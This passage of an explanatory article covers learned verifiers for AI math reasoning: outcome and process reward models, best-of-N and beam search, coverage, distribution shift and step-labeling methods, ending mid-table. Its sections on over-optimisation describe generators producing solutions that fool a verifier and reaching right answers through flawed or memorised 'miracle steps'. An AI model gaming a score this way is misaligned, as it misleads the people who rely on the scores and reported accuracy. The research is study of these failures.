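# Learned Verifiers for AI Reasoning: How Models Score Candidate Solutions and Why the Scores Fail on Unfamiliar Problems

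## How a model's attempts are scored and selected

A learned verifier is a trained model that scores attempts at a problem without access to the true answer. Language models pick each word partly at random, so a model that tries the same problem ten times writes ten different solutions, and often some are right and some wrong. A developer can let the model make many attempts, score them all with the verifier, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained such verifiers for school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes drawing many solutions and keeping one as a standard way to make language models more accurate.

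The generator is the model that writes the solutions, and a candidate is any complete or partial solution it writes. The learned verifier may be a separate network or the generator itself given a different instruction. Either way, its scores depend on what it learned in training and can be wrong. A real test is a check whose result does not come from a trained model, such as running a program, applying the rules of a game or checking a formal proof with a proof checker.

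### Four attempts at one problem

One of the problems Cobbe and colleagues print goes roughly like this. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? Four times two dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Suppose a generator tries it four times and a learned verifier gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. (The problem is real; the attempts and scores are an invention for illustration.)

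| Candidate | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, so 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.74 |
| B | 4 dozen is 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.41 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| D | 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 12 = 8 | 8 | 0.82 |

Majority voting keeps the most frequent final answer, even if it has well under half the votes. Here it returns 3, because B and C both omit the "two" in "two dozen". Best-of-N draws N complete candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it returns D, whose answer is 8. D's working is tidy until the last step, where it divides by the number of cookies in a dozen instead of the number of people. D is a false positive, a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts or ranks highly. Without D, the same scores would lead best-of-N to the correct answer, while majority voting would still return 3.

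A real test would return A. A one-line program could multiply each proposed answer by 16 and look for 96, which rejects 3 and 8 and accepts 6. But somebody first has to turn the English into that equation, which is most of the work of solving the problem. This is why Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, count word problems among the tasks without an automatic checker, while programs have test suites and formal proofs have proof checkers. Researchers can mark word problems against an answer key, but a user with a new problem has no key. Real tests are also imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Even so, test suites and trained scores fail in different ways, and the AI researcher François Chollet has objected that a trained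 score cannot replace a test suite.

A verifier's scores can also guide the generator while it is writing a solution. In beam search, the generator writes K possible first steps, a learned verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b. The generator then writes K/b different next steps for each one kept, which brings the total back to K. The scoring and pruning repeat until the remaining solutions reach an answer. If the verifier gives a low score to the first step of the only correct solution, the search loses that solution for good. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that such losses eventually make the search perform worse than plain repeated sampling.

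### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on learned verifiers comes from mathematics, where a final answer is easy to mark. Three collections of problems recur:

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems by human writers, each taking between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic; Cobbe and colleagues released it, and Beth's cookies come from it.
- MATH holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5 across seven subjects, as *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes.
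- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard exam for strong high-school students; the 2026 edition, on LLM Stats' *AIME 2026* page, has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 000 to 999.

None of these benchmarks is hard for the best current models. Vals AI, which tracks scores on its *AIME* page, no longer runs the exam on new models because the top score had reached 98.13% by April 2026. Experiments on these benchmarks mostly use smaller models, which still make enough mistakes for a verifier to be useful.

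### Coverage, and why it is not enough

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, whether or not that candidate is selected. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which increases with n. A generator that solves the cookie problem one time in four has a 68% chance of producing at least one correct candidate in four attempts and a 99% chance in sixteen.

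Coverage rises more slowly over a whole benchmark, because some problems are far harder than others. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Measured problem by problem, coverage is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage, and that actual coverage falls further below that limit the more the problems vary in difficulty.

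Researchers estimate coverage without rerunning the generator for every sample size. They draw N candidates for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of k candidates includes at least one correct one. That chance is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the cookies, N is 4 and c is 1. Three of the six possible pairs leave out A, so coverage with two attempts is one half. Papers often write this quantity as pass@k.

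Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem. On 128 randomly chosen MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where test suites check the candidates, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Because the test suite identifies the working fix, higher coverage there means more fixed bugs. MATH had no such test, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by the top score from a learned reward model (another name for a verifier), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

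Emadi (2026) notes in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that a study may generate 100 answers to a question and count it as solved if any one is correct, but users of a question-answering service get one answer, so they benefit only if the system picks a correct one. Iyengar expresses this as a product: the chance of success is the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the system selects it, given that it exists. For the MATH figures above, the second factor is about 0.49 with 100 candidates and 0.42 with 10,000. Correct candidates were very rare for most of the extra problems that sampling "solved", and the selectors failed on nearly all of these problems.

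This is expected of majority voting, because a few rare correct candidates do not change which answer is most common. Bay and Yearick show that with more attempts, the vote settles on the answer the generator is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more sampling makes the wrong result more certain. They tested a very small Llama model on 500 MATH problems, with 256 attempts at each. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. More than half of that 45% came from problems the model got wrong more often than right. Voting still succeeded on these problems because the errors were scattered over many different answers, so the correct one could win with a minority of the votes.

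In principle, a learned verifier doesn't have that limit and could pick a single correct candidate out of ten thousand, as long as the candidate contains some sign that it is correct. There is some evidence that correct candidates do. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the right answer, and in over 90% of them the reasoning was also sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. The correct answers were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, at least on easy arithmetic.

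When correct candidates are rare, even a fairly accurate verifier can accept more wrong candidates than correct ones. For example, a verifier might accept 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, 90% of those it accepts are correct, but if only 1% are correct, that share falls to about 8%, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed. Iyengar proves that if a system picks at random among the accepted candidates for a problem, sampling more candidates raises its success rate towards this share but never above it.

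Better generators have not closed the gap between coverage and the accuracy of selected answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A perfect selector would gain that much accuracy over a single attempt. In the paper's own experiments, in which smaller open models judged their own solutions, the gap grew with the number of candidates.

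### Three kinds of distribution shift

A verifier learns from problems paired with labeled candidate solutions. Distribution shift is any difference between these examples and what the verifier later judges, and it can arise in three ways.

A verifier may have to score solutions to problems unlike those in its training data. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that two widely used training sets for verifiers draw their problems only from GSM8K and MATH, so an Olympiad problem is unfamiliar to a verifier trained on those sets.

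The problems can also stay the same while the solutions look different. Zhu and colleagues gave several models one puzzle, to find five numbers from the sums of their pairs. GPT-4o reasoned its way through, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small Qwen model tried cases one by one. A verifier that has seen only one of these approaches may misjudge the others. Candidate A, for example, could begin "let x be the number of cookies each person eats", which would be unfamiliar to a verifier trained on step-by-step arithmetic even if it had seen the problem before. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call a change in the problems prompt shift and a change in the solutions response shift, and they tested the two separately. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news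 articles, with the same people judging both. To test response shift, they kept the prompts and had a different model write the responses.

The third kind can arise even when the problems and the generator stay the same, because selecting for a high score, or training a generator to earn one, favours candidates that the verifier overrates. Cobbe and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, using test problems similar to the training problems and candidates from the same generator whose solutions had trained the verifier. Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more candidates per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. They attribute the fall to larger searches finding more solutions that fool the verifier. Suppose a mistake as persuasive as D's occurs once in a thousand attempts. It will hardly ever appear among four candidates, but it very probably will among 3,000, and a rule that always takes the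 highest score will then return it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes selection from training. Best-of-N can only return something the generator has already written, so it concentrates on errors the generator could already make, while training changes the generator and can make a once-rare error common. Either can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods and found a similar relationship in both between the learned score and a "gold" score that stood in for true quality. Wahi also notes that a verifier can badly misjudge ordinary candidates even without distribution shift, and that an error that raises every score equally does no harm because the ranking stays the same.

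In practice the kinds of shift overlap, and they also get mixed up with plain difficulty. A harder problem is often a less familiar one, and it leaves fewer correct candidates to find. Yu and colleagues tried to pull these apart by training on MATH levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 and testing on level 4, so that the unfamiliar problems were of middling difficulty. (The generator missed level 4 in training as well, so the comparison does not isolate the verifier completely.)

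One way to measure when a learned verifier picks out correct solutions, and when it stops doing so, is to calculate how much of the gap between a majority vote and full coverage it recovers. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), with 16 candidates per problem, a learned selector recovered 28.86% of that gap on an older set of hard geometry problems and 12.54% on a shifted set.

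## Scoring the whole solution by its final answer

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned verifier trained to predict whether a complete solution reaches the right final answer. Nobody has to read any solutions to train one. The developer needs a generator and a set of problems with an answer key:

1. The generator writes many candidates for each training problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and labels the candidate 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
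3. A second model reads the problem and the candidate and outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts the model to bring p closer to the labels.
4. For a new problem, which has no key, the trained model supplies the scores for best-of-N.

The third step needs a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is cross-entropy:

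loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, so only one of the two terms counts for any candidate. Candidate A in the cookie problem has the right answer and a score of 0.74, so its loss is −log 0.74, or about 0.30. Candidate D has a wrong answer and a score of 0.82, so its loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.71. Training on these two would mostly push D's score down. The loss has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can produce a very large loss. Squared error, (p − y)², is a common alternative and never exceeds 1.

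### The GSM8K verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues developed this recipe for GSM8K. At about the same time, Shen and colleagues proposed a single model that both writes and ranks solutions. Cobbe's team started from two GPT-3 models, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained the generator on the 7,500 training problems for only two epochs (passes through the data). Longer training kept improving its single best attempt but made its attempts more alike, so coverage with 100 attempts fell. The generator then wrote 100 candidates for each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and the team trained the verifier on these for one epoch.

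The verifier was also a language model, which started as a copy of the generator with a small extra output for the score. Training it to predict the text of solutions as well as score them made its scores more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error for the scores and found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference.

Their baseline was fine-tuning, which here means training a model on the worked solutions and letting it answer once. With the full training set and 100 candidates per test problem, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier together did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing 100 solutions with the small model takes more computation than writing one with the large model, even before scoring them.

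Accuracy peaked at about 400 candidates per problem. Letting several of the top-ranked candidates vote on the answer was more accurate than using the top-ranked candidate's answer. Three to five voters worked best with 100 candidates, and about 30 worked best with 3,200.

Two findings suggest that these verifiers learned something cruder than checking the mathematics. The first is that the verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think it overfitted to the correct answers. All 100 candidates for a training problem are checked against the same right answer, so a model can fit the labels by memorising that number and ignoring the working, which is useless on a new problem. The second is that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may often rely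 on "relatively coarse heuristics" that separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

### A score after every token

A verifier can give one score at the end of a solution or a new score after every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes as a unit. Scoring every token requires no new labels. Training copies the solution's single label to every position and adds up the losses:

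loss = −Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the score after token t. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets the label 0, including those in correct steps.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained to score a solution throughout learned more slowly at first than one trained to give a single score, but ended up more accurate. The single-score verifier soon began to overfit. The researchers suggest that scoring throughout pushes the model to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising the final answer. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, brought the single-score verifier to a similar accuracy.

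Copying the label also changes what the scores mean. Suppose the generator writes 100 solutions to the cookie problem, and 40 of them begin "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". Of those 40, 30 go on to reach the right answer and 10 go wrong later. The verifier sees the same opening 40 times, with the label 1 on 30 occasions and 0 on 10. It has to give the opening a single score v, and the total squared error is

30(v − 1)² + 10v²

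This is smallest when v = 30/40 = 0.75, and so is cross-entropy. So the best score for the opening is the share of solutions with that opening that reached the correct answer, which estimates the generator's chance of succeeding from there.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove this for partial solutions in general. For any opening x, the score that minimises the squared error is

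f(x) = (sampled solutions that start with x and end correctly) / (sampled solutions that start with x)

A model that estimates this chance for partial solutions is an outcome value model (OVM). The same trained network can serve as an ORM when it scores a finished solution, and as an OVM when it scores an unfinished one and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Without an OVM, estimating this chance would mean finishing every partial solution many times and counting the successes, which takes far more computation.

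The proof applies to an ideal model with plenty of samples. In practice, most long openings occur only once in the training data, so the model gets a single label of 0 or 1 for each and has to generalise from similar openings. The estimate also depends on the generator. If the generator usually makes mistakes in algebra, a correct opening such as "let x be the number of cookies each person eats" will have a low value, even though a better generator could easily reach the right answer from there.

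A step can also be correct without helping to reach the answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. A player who starts with 1 + 1 = 2 has made no arithmetic error, but 2, 4 and 6 cannot make 24. Yu, Gao and Wang labelled steps twice, once for logical correctness alone and once for whether they also contributed to the right answer. The two labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

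They then used an OVM to guide beam search, with small open models generating the solutions. The table gives accuracy with 100 sampled solutions, except for the single-attempt result.

| Method | GSM8K, Llama2-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | Game of 24, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 38.6% | 58.4% | 11% |
| Majority voting | 57.4% | 72.6% | 11.7% |
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 71.9% | 84.7% | 95.3% |
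| Beam search with an OVM | 73.8% | 84.7% | 98.3% |

Most of the improvement over voting came from having a learned score, rather than from using it to steer the search. Steering helped more when there were fewer samples. With 20 samples in the Game of 24, beam search reached 78.7% and best-of-N reached 65.3%. All of these tests used problems like the training problems, and Yu, Gao and Wang do not settle how well a value model works on other kinds.

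### Right answers from wrong working

An answer key can't tell whether a solution deserved its answer. Suppose the generator makes a fifth attempt at the cookie problem, candidate E:

- 4 + 2 = 6 dozen, so Beth bakes 72 cookies.
- 72 ÷ 12 = 6, so each person eats 6.

E adds the batches to the dozens instead of multiplying them, which gives it three quarters of the true number of cookies. Then, like D, it divides by 12 instead of 16, which makes each share four thirds as large. The two errors cancel, so E gets the right answer. If Beth baked six batches, the correct answer would be 9 and E's method would give 8.

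The answer check labels E with a 1. If the verifier gives E a low score, the loss penalizes it, and training pushes the score up. If the verifier scores every token, "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" is also labeled 1, and so is the division by 12, the same error that made D wrong.

One such accident does little harm. If 1,000 training solutions wrongly divide by 12 and 20 of them happen to reach the right answer, the score that best fits the labels for that mistake is still about 0.02. A verifier can therefore learn from outcome labels to give bad reasoning low scores. Cobbe and colleagues show a hand-picked example in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer.

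Sampling more solutions to a problem can't expose a mistake that always gives the right answer to that problem. If Beth had 12 people to feed, for example, dividing by 12 would give the right number every time. Students make such mistakes too. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how AI tutors judge students' reasoning, found that two types of question produced 71% of the cases in which a misconception led to a correct answer. One was (−8) − (−5). Some students reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative so -3", which gives the right answer here but the wrong one for (−5) − (−8).

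Language models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions from a small Qwen model into six types. The most common is applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Others include numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and generalising from a few cases to a rule that happens to be true.

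In one type of flaw, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, the working breaks down and the correct result then appears with no derivation. To find out where the result came from, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely guesses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model had probably memorised some answers from its training text. If so, the label 1 reflects the model's memory and is not evidence that the written steps were sound.

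### How common they are, and what they do to the gains from sampling

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers matched the key. Their "false positives" are solutions that pass the answer check despite flawed working, unlike D, which has a wrong answer that the verifier misjudges. The readers looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They were allowed to ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer and mistakes that the solution later corrected.

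One of the solutions they print lists seven steps with headings such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", carries out none of them, and then states the correct answer, 245. In another, the model needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It miscalculates the sum as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but still gets the correct whole-number part, 3.

The problems came from MATH, three years of AIME, and Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems. When a 72-billion-parameter ORM chose among 256 candidates from a large Qwen mathematics model, the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning increased with the difficulty of the benchmark. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that the reasoning behind right answers was mostly sound on the much easier GSM8K. On AIME, the share with flawed reasoning was higher for general-purpose Llama models than for Qwen models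 specialised in mathematics, even when the Qwen model was much smaller.

Flawed solutions can change which model looks better. Wang and colleagues compared two small Qwen mathematics models on the 90 AIME problems, again choosing among 256 candidates with the ORM. One model had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. It got 27 problems right (30.0%), but 7 of those solutions had flawed working. The other model got 25 right (27.8%), 4 of them with flawed working, so it had one more sound solution despite its lower score. A difference of one problem proves little about the two training methods, but a two-point lead can come entirely from solutions with flawed working.

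Newer models that reason at length before answering seem to do better, though the evidence is thinner. Among 69 correct answers from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, Wang and colleagues found two with errors in the final write-up. Many of the other write-ups left out so much that readers could hardly check them. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in one model's solutions to AIME 2026. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects in solutions with correct answers and 2.31 in those with wrong answers. On that evidence, the final answer is a useful but noisy label for the quality of the reasoning.

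The rates also depend on what counts as a flaw. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained a reasoning error but reached the correct answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The other errors were in abandoned or repaired attempts, side remarks, or calculations where the slip didn't affect the conclusion. The error in the cube-root solution above would be one of these harmless slips, but Wang and colleagues count the solution as flawed.

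Models are more likely to miss serious flaws in a solution when its final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), leading models graded solutions on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave full marks to at most 2.6% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When only the reasoning was wrong, the share ranged from 16.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 74.8% for OpenAI's older o1. Wang and colleagues found something similar in the internal representations of Llama and Qwen models. Correct and incorrect solutions formed fairly distinct groups, but solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning were scattered across both.

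In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally rose with the number of candidates, whether measured by the answer key or by human reading, so the improvement from sampling was real. But the answer key overstated accuracy at every sample size.

Scoring by final answer inflates coverage more than best-of-N accuracy, because each extra attempt is another chance to hit the right number by luck. On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues gave a small model trained only on final answers 1,024 attempts per problem. Its coverage was 57.9% by the answer key, but 26.7% when they also required sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy on AIME shrank considerably when people checked the reasoning. Some of the correct answers that a verifier fails to select on hard problems therefore come from solutions that a careful reader would also have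 rejected.

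## Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, based on the problem and the solution up to and including that step. Training on final answers pushes an ORM to score candidate E highly, because 6 is the right answer. A PRM can learn from labels on individual steps, so it can give E a low score at its first line, "4 + 2 = 6 dozen".

The developer has to decide what counts as a step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its generator to start each step on a new line, while *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines. Both PRMs are language models that produce a score at the end of each step. They read from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on later steps. The loss is usually the same cross-entropy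 as for an ORM that scores every token, except that each step has its own label. The labels can therefore change from 1 to 0 partway through a solution, but getting them is the hard part of training a PRM.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to mark the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers could choose from three labels:

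- Neutral: the step is reasonable, correct and easy to check.
- Positive: the step is all of that and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative: anything else.

A valid but unhelpful step, such as 1 + 1 = 2 in the Game of 24 example, would be labeled neutral. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Lightman and colleagues had them stop at the first negative step so that training on step labels could be compared more directly with training on outcome labels. An outcome label already shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the location of the first one. Stopping there also saved labor.

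For most of the dataset, they ranked many solutions per problem with their latest PRM and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. Because these solutions scored well but were wrong, the PRM must have overrated at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM instead of human labelers, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

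Human labels have errors too. To join the main phase, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers later removed people whose work quality fell too low.

### Labels from rollouts

A rollout is a continuation that a model writes from a given step to a final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts to label steps without human labelers. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimated it as follows:

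1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, finish it N times.
3. Check the N final answers against the answer key.
4. Take the share of correct answers as a soft label, or use a hard label, which is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Math-Shepherd labeled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems this way, with eight rollouts per step, and trained its PRM on the hard labels.

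Candidate B in the cookie problem begins "4 dozen is 48 cookies", which is wrong because each batch is two dozen. Suppose the completer continues from there eight times. Six rollouts keep the 48 and get 3, while the other two correct the total to 96 and get 6, the correct answer. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25, but the hard label is 1, so training on the hard label teaches the PRM to score this wrong step as good. A correct algebraic opening can also get a 0 if the completer is bad at algebra and all eight rollouts fail.

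With hard labels, more rollouts make a wrong step more likely to get a 1 and a correct step less likely to get a 0. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer 5% of the time from a certain wrong step and 30% of the time from a certain correct step. With four rollouts, the wrong step has a 19% chance of getting a 1 and the correct step has a 24% chance of getting a 0. With eight rollouts, those chances are 34% and 6%.

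Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts, 86% of the hard labels were correct, but accuracy fell with more rollouts, apparently because more wrong steps passed. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as rollouts increased, although PRMs trained on either kind of label performed about equally well. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the questions gave much worse ones. This suggests that rollout labels are least reliable on hard or unfamiliar problems.

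Researchers still use rollouts. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a PRM for writing software tests. Its labels mostly depend on how a step's success rate compares with the rate before it, rather than with a fixed threshold. The researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%.

### Labels from a language model

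A developer can also ask a language model whether each step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model a problem and a solution divided into paragraphs. They told it to check the paragraphs in order, stop at the first error and explain it. This method needs no rollouts or answer key, but the labels depend on how well the model can check mathematics.

They also depend on how clear the question is. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a PRM for systems that look up documents before answering. A Qwen model labeled the steps, and the researchers agreed with 84% of its labels on a sample of 50 solutions. They also compared its labels with a stronger model's using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether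 a thought added useful new information, though these made up just a tenth of the sample.

### "This step is correct" and "this path will probably succeed"

A step score can estimate either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. In the Game of 24 example, 1 + 1 = 2 is correct, but 24 can't be reached after it. A solution can also contain a wrong step and still probably succeed, if the generator nearly always corrects that kind of mistake.

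Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether a step is correct, and use "value model" for models that predict success. By this definition, the OVM and PRMs trained on rollouts are all value models. Rollout labels depend partly on the completer, so a better completer would raise the soft label for "4 dozen is 48 cookies" even though the step would still be wrong.

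Some instructions for human labelers mix the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes asking people to find the first "significant error", following earlier work by Uesato and colleagues. A step is a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect, or if it must be revised for the solution to reach the right answer. The step 1 + 1 = 2 would count as an error under this rule, but could be neutral in PRM800K.

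The useful score for finding a mistake is whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that estimating how likely each partial solution is to succeed may be more useful for choosing which one to continue.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to connect step scores to the final answer. Their model estimates h(t), the chance that step t puts the solution into a state from which it can't reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still on track after t steps is then

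S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the first three values of h are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, then S(3) is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.65. After the last step, S is the estimated chance that the answer is right.

In one test on 500 MATH problems, verifiers built on a small Qwen model each chose among 128 candidates per problem. This method chose a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With a Llama model on a variant of GSM8K, the ordinary PRM did slightly better, 68.9% to 68.5%. Training also treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct, so it would reward both of candidate E's mistakes.

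### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs one score per candidate. The usual choices are the lowest step score, the product of all the step scores, and the score of the last step. They can disagree about which candidate is better. Here are two more attempts at the cookie problem, with invented scores:

| Step | Candidate F | Score | Candidate G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let x be each person's share | 0.90 | A batch is 2 × 12 = 24 cookies | 0.99 |
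| 2 | 16 people eat 16x cookies | 0.90 | 4 batches are 96 cookies | 0.99 |
| 3 | Beth bakes 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 | 0.90 | 12 people share them | 0.75 |
| 4 | So 16x = 96 | 0.90 | 96 ÷ 12 = 8 | 0.99 |
| 5 | x = 6 | 0.90 | Each person eats 8 | 0.99 |
| **Minimum** | | **0.90** | | **0.75** |
| **Product** | | **0.59** | | **0.72** |
| **Last step** | | **0.90** | | **0.99** |

Solution F is correct, and solution G gets the number of people wrong. Ranking by the minimum step score puts F first because G has the weakest single step. Ranking by the product puts G first because five slightly low scores reduce F's product more than one lower score reduces G's. Ranking by the last step's score also puts G first, because its final line follows from the line before it.

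Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, and they interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. The product tends to favor short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a ten-step solution gets 0.60. Wang, Li and colleagues used the minimum step score, which is 0.95 for both solutions.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that neither rule suits a model trained on rollouts. Suppose its scores for a solution are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Each score is a new forecast of the same final result, and the last one covers the whole solution. Multiplying them gives 0.22, even though the last forecast is a 100% chance of success. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, choose the rule according to how the PRM was trained. They use the last score for a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance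 of success, and the minimum for a Qwen PRM that looks for the first error.

The experimental support for this is mixed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried all three rules with eight candidates per problem and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. A Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels did best with the last score (65.4%, against 64.9% for the minimum and 64.3% for the product), while one trained on PRM800K did best with the minimum (65.6%). But the original Math-Shepherd PRM did slightly better with the minimum than with the last score. A Skywork PRM did best with the last score on solutions from a smaller generator and with the product on solutions from a larger one.

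### Comparing the three kinds of label

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, first trained PRMs on rollout labels for about 500,000 problems. But with eight candidates per problem, the PRMs were less accurate on average than majority voting. To find out why, they trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels and gave them two tests.

One test was best-of-N with eight candidates. The other was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there isn't one. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, notes that ProcessBench includes harder problems than earlier tests, up to Olympiad level. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

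| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
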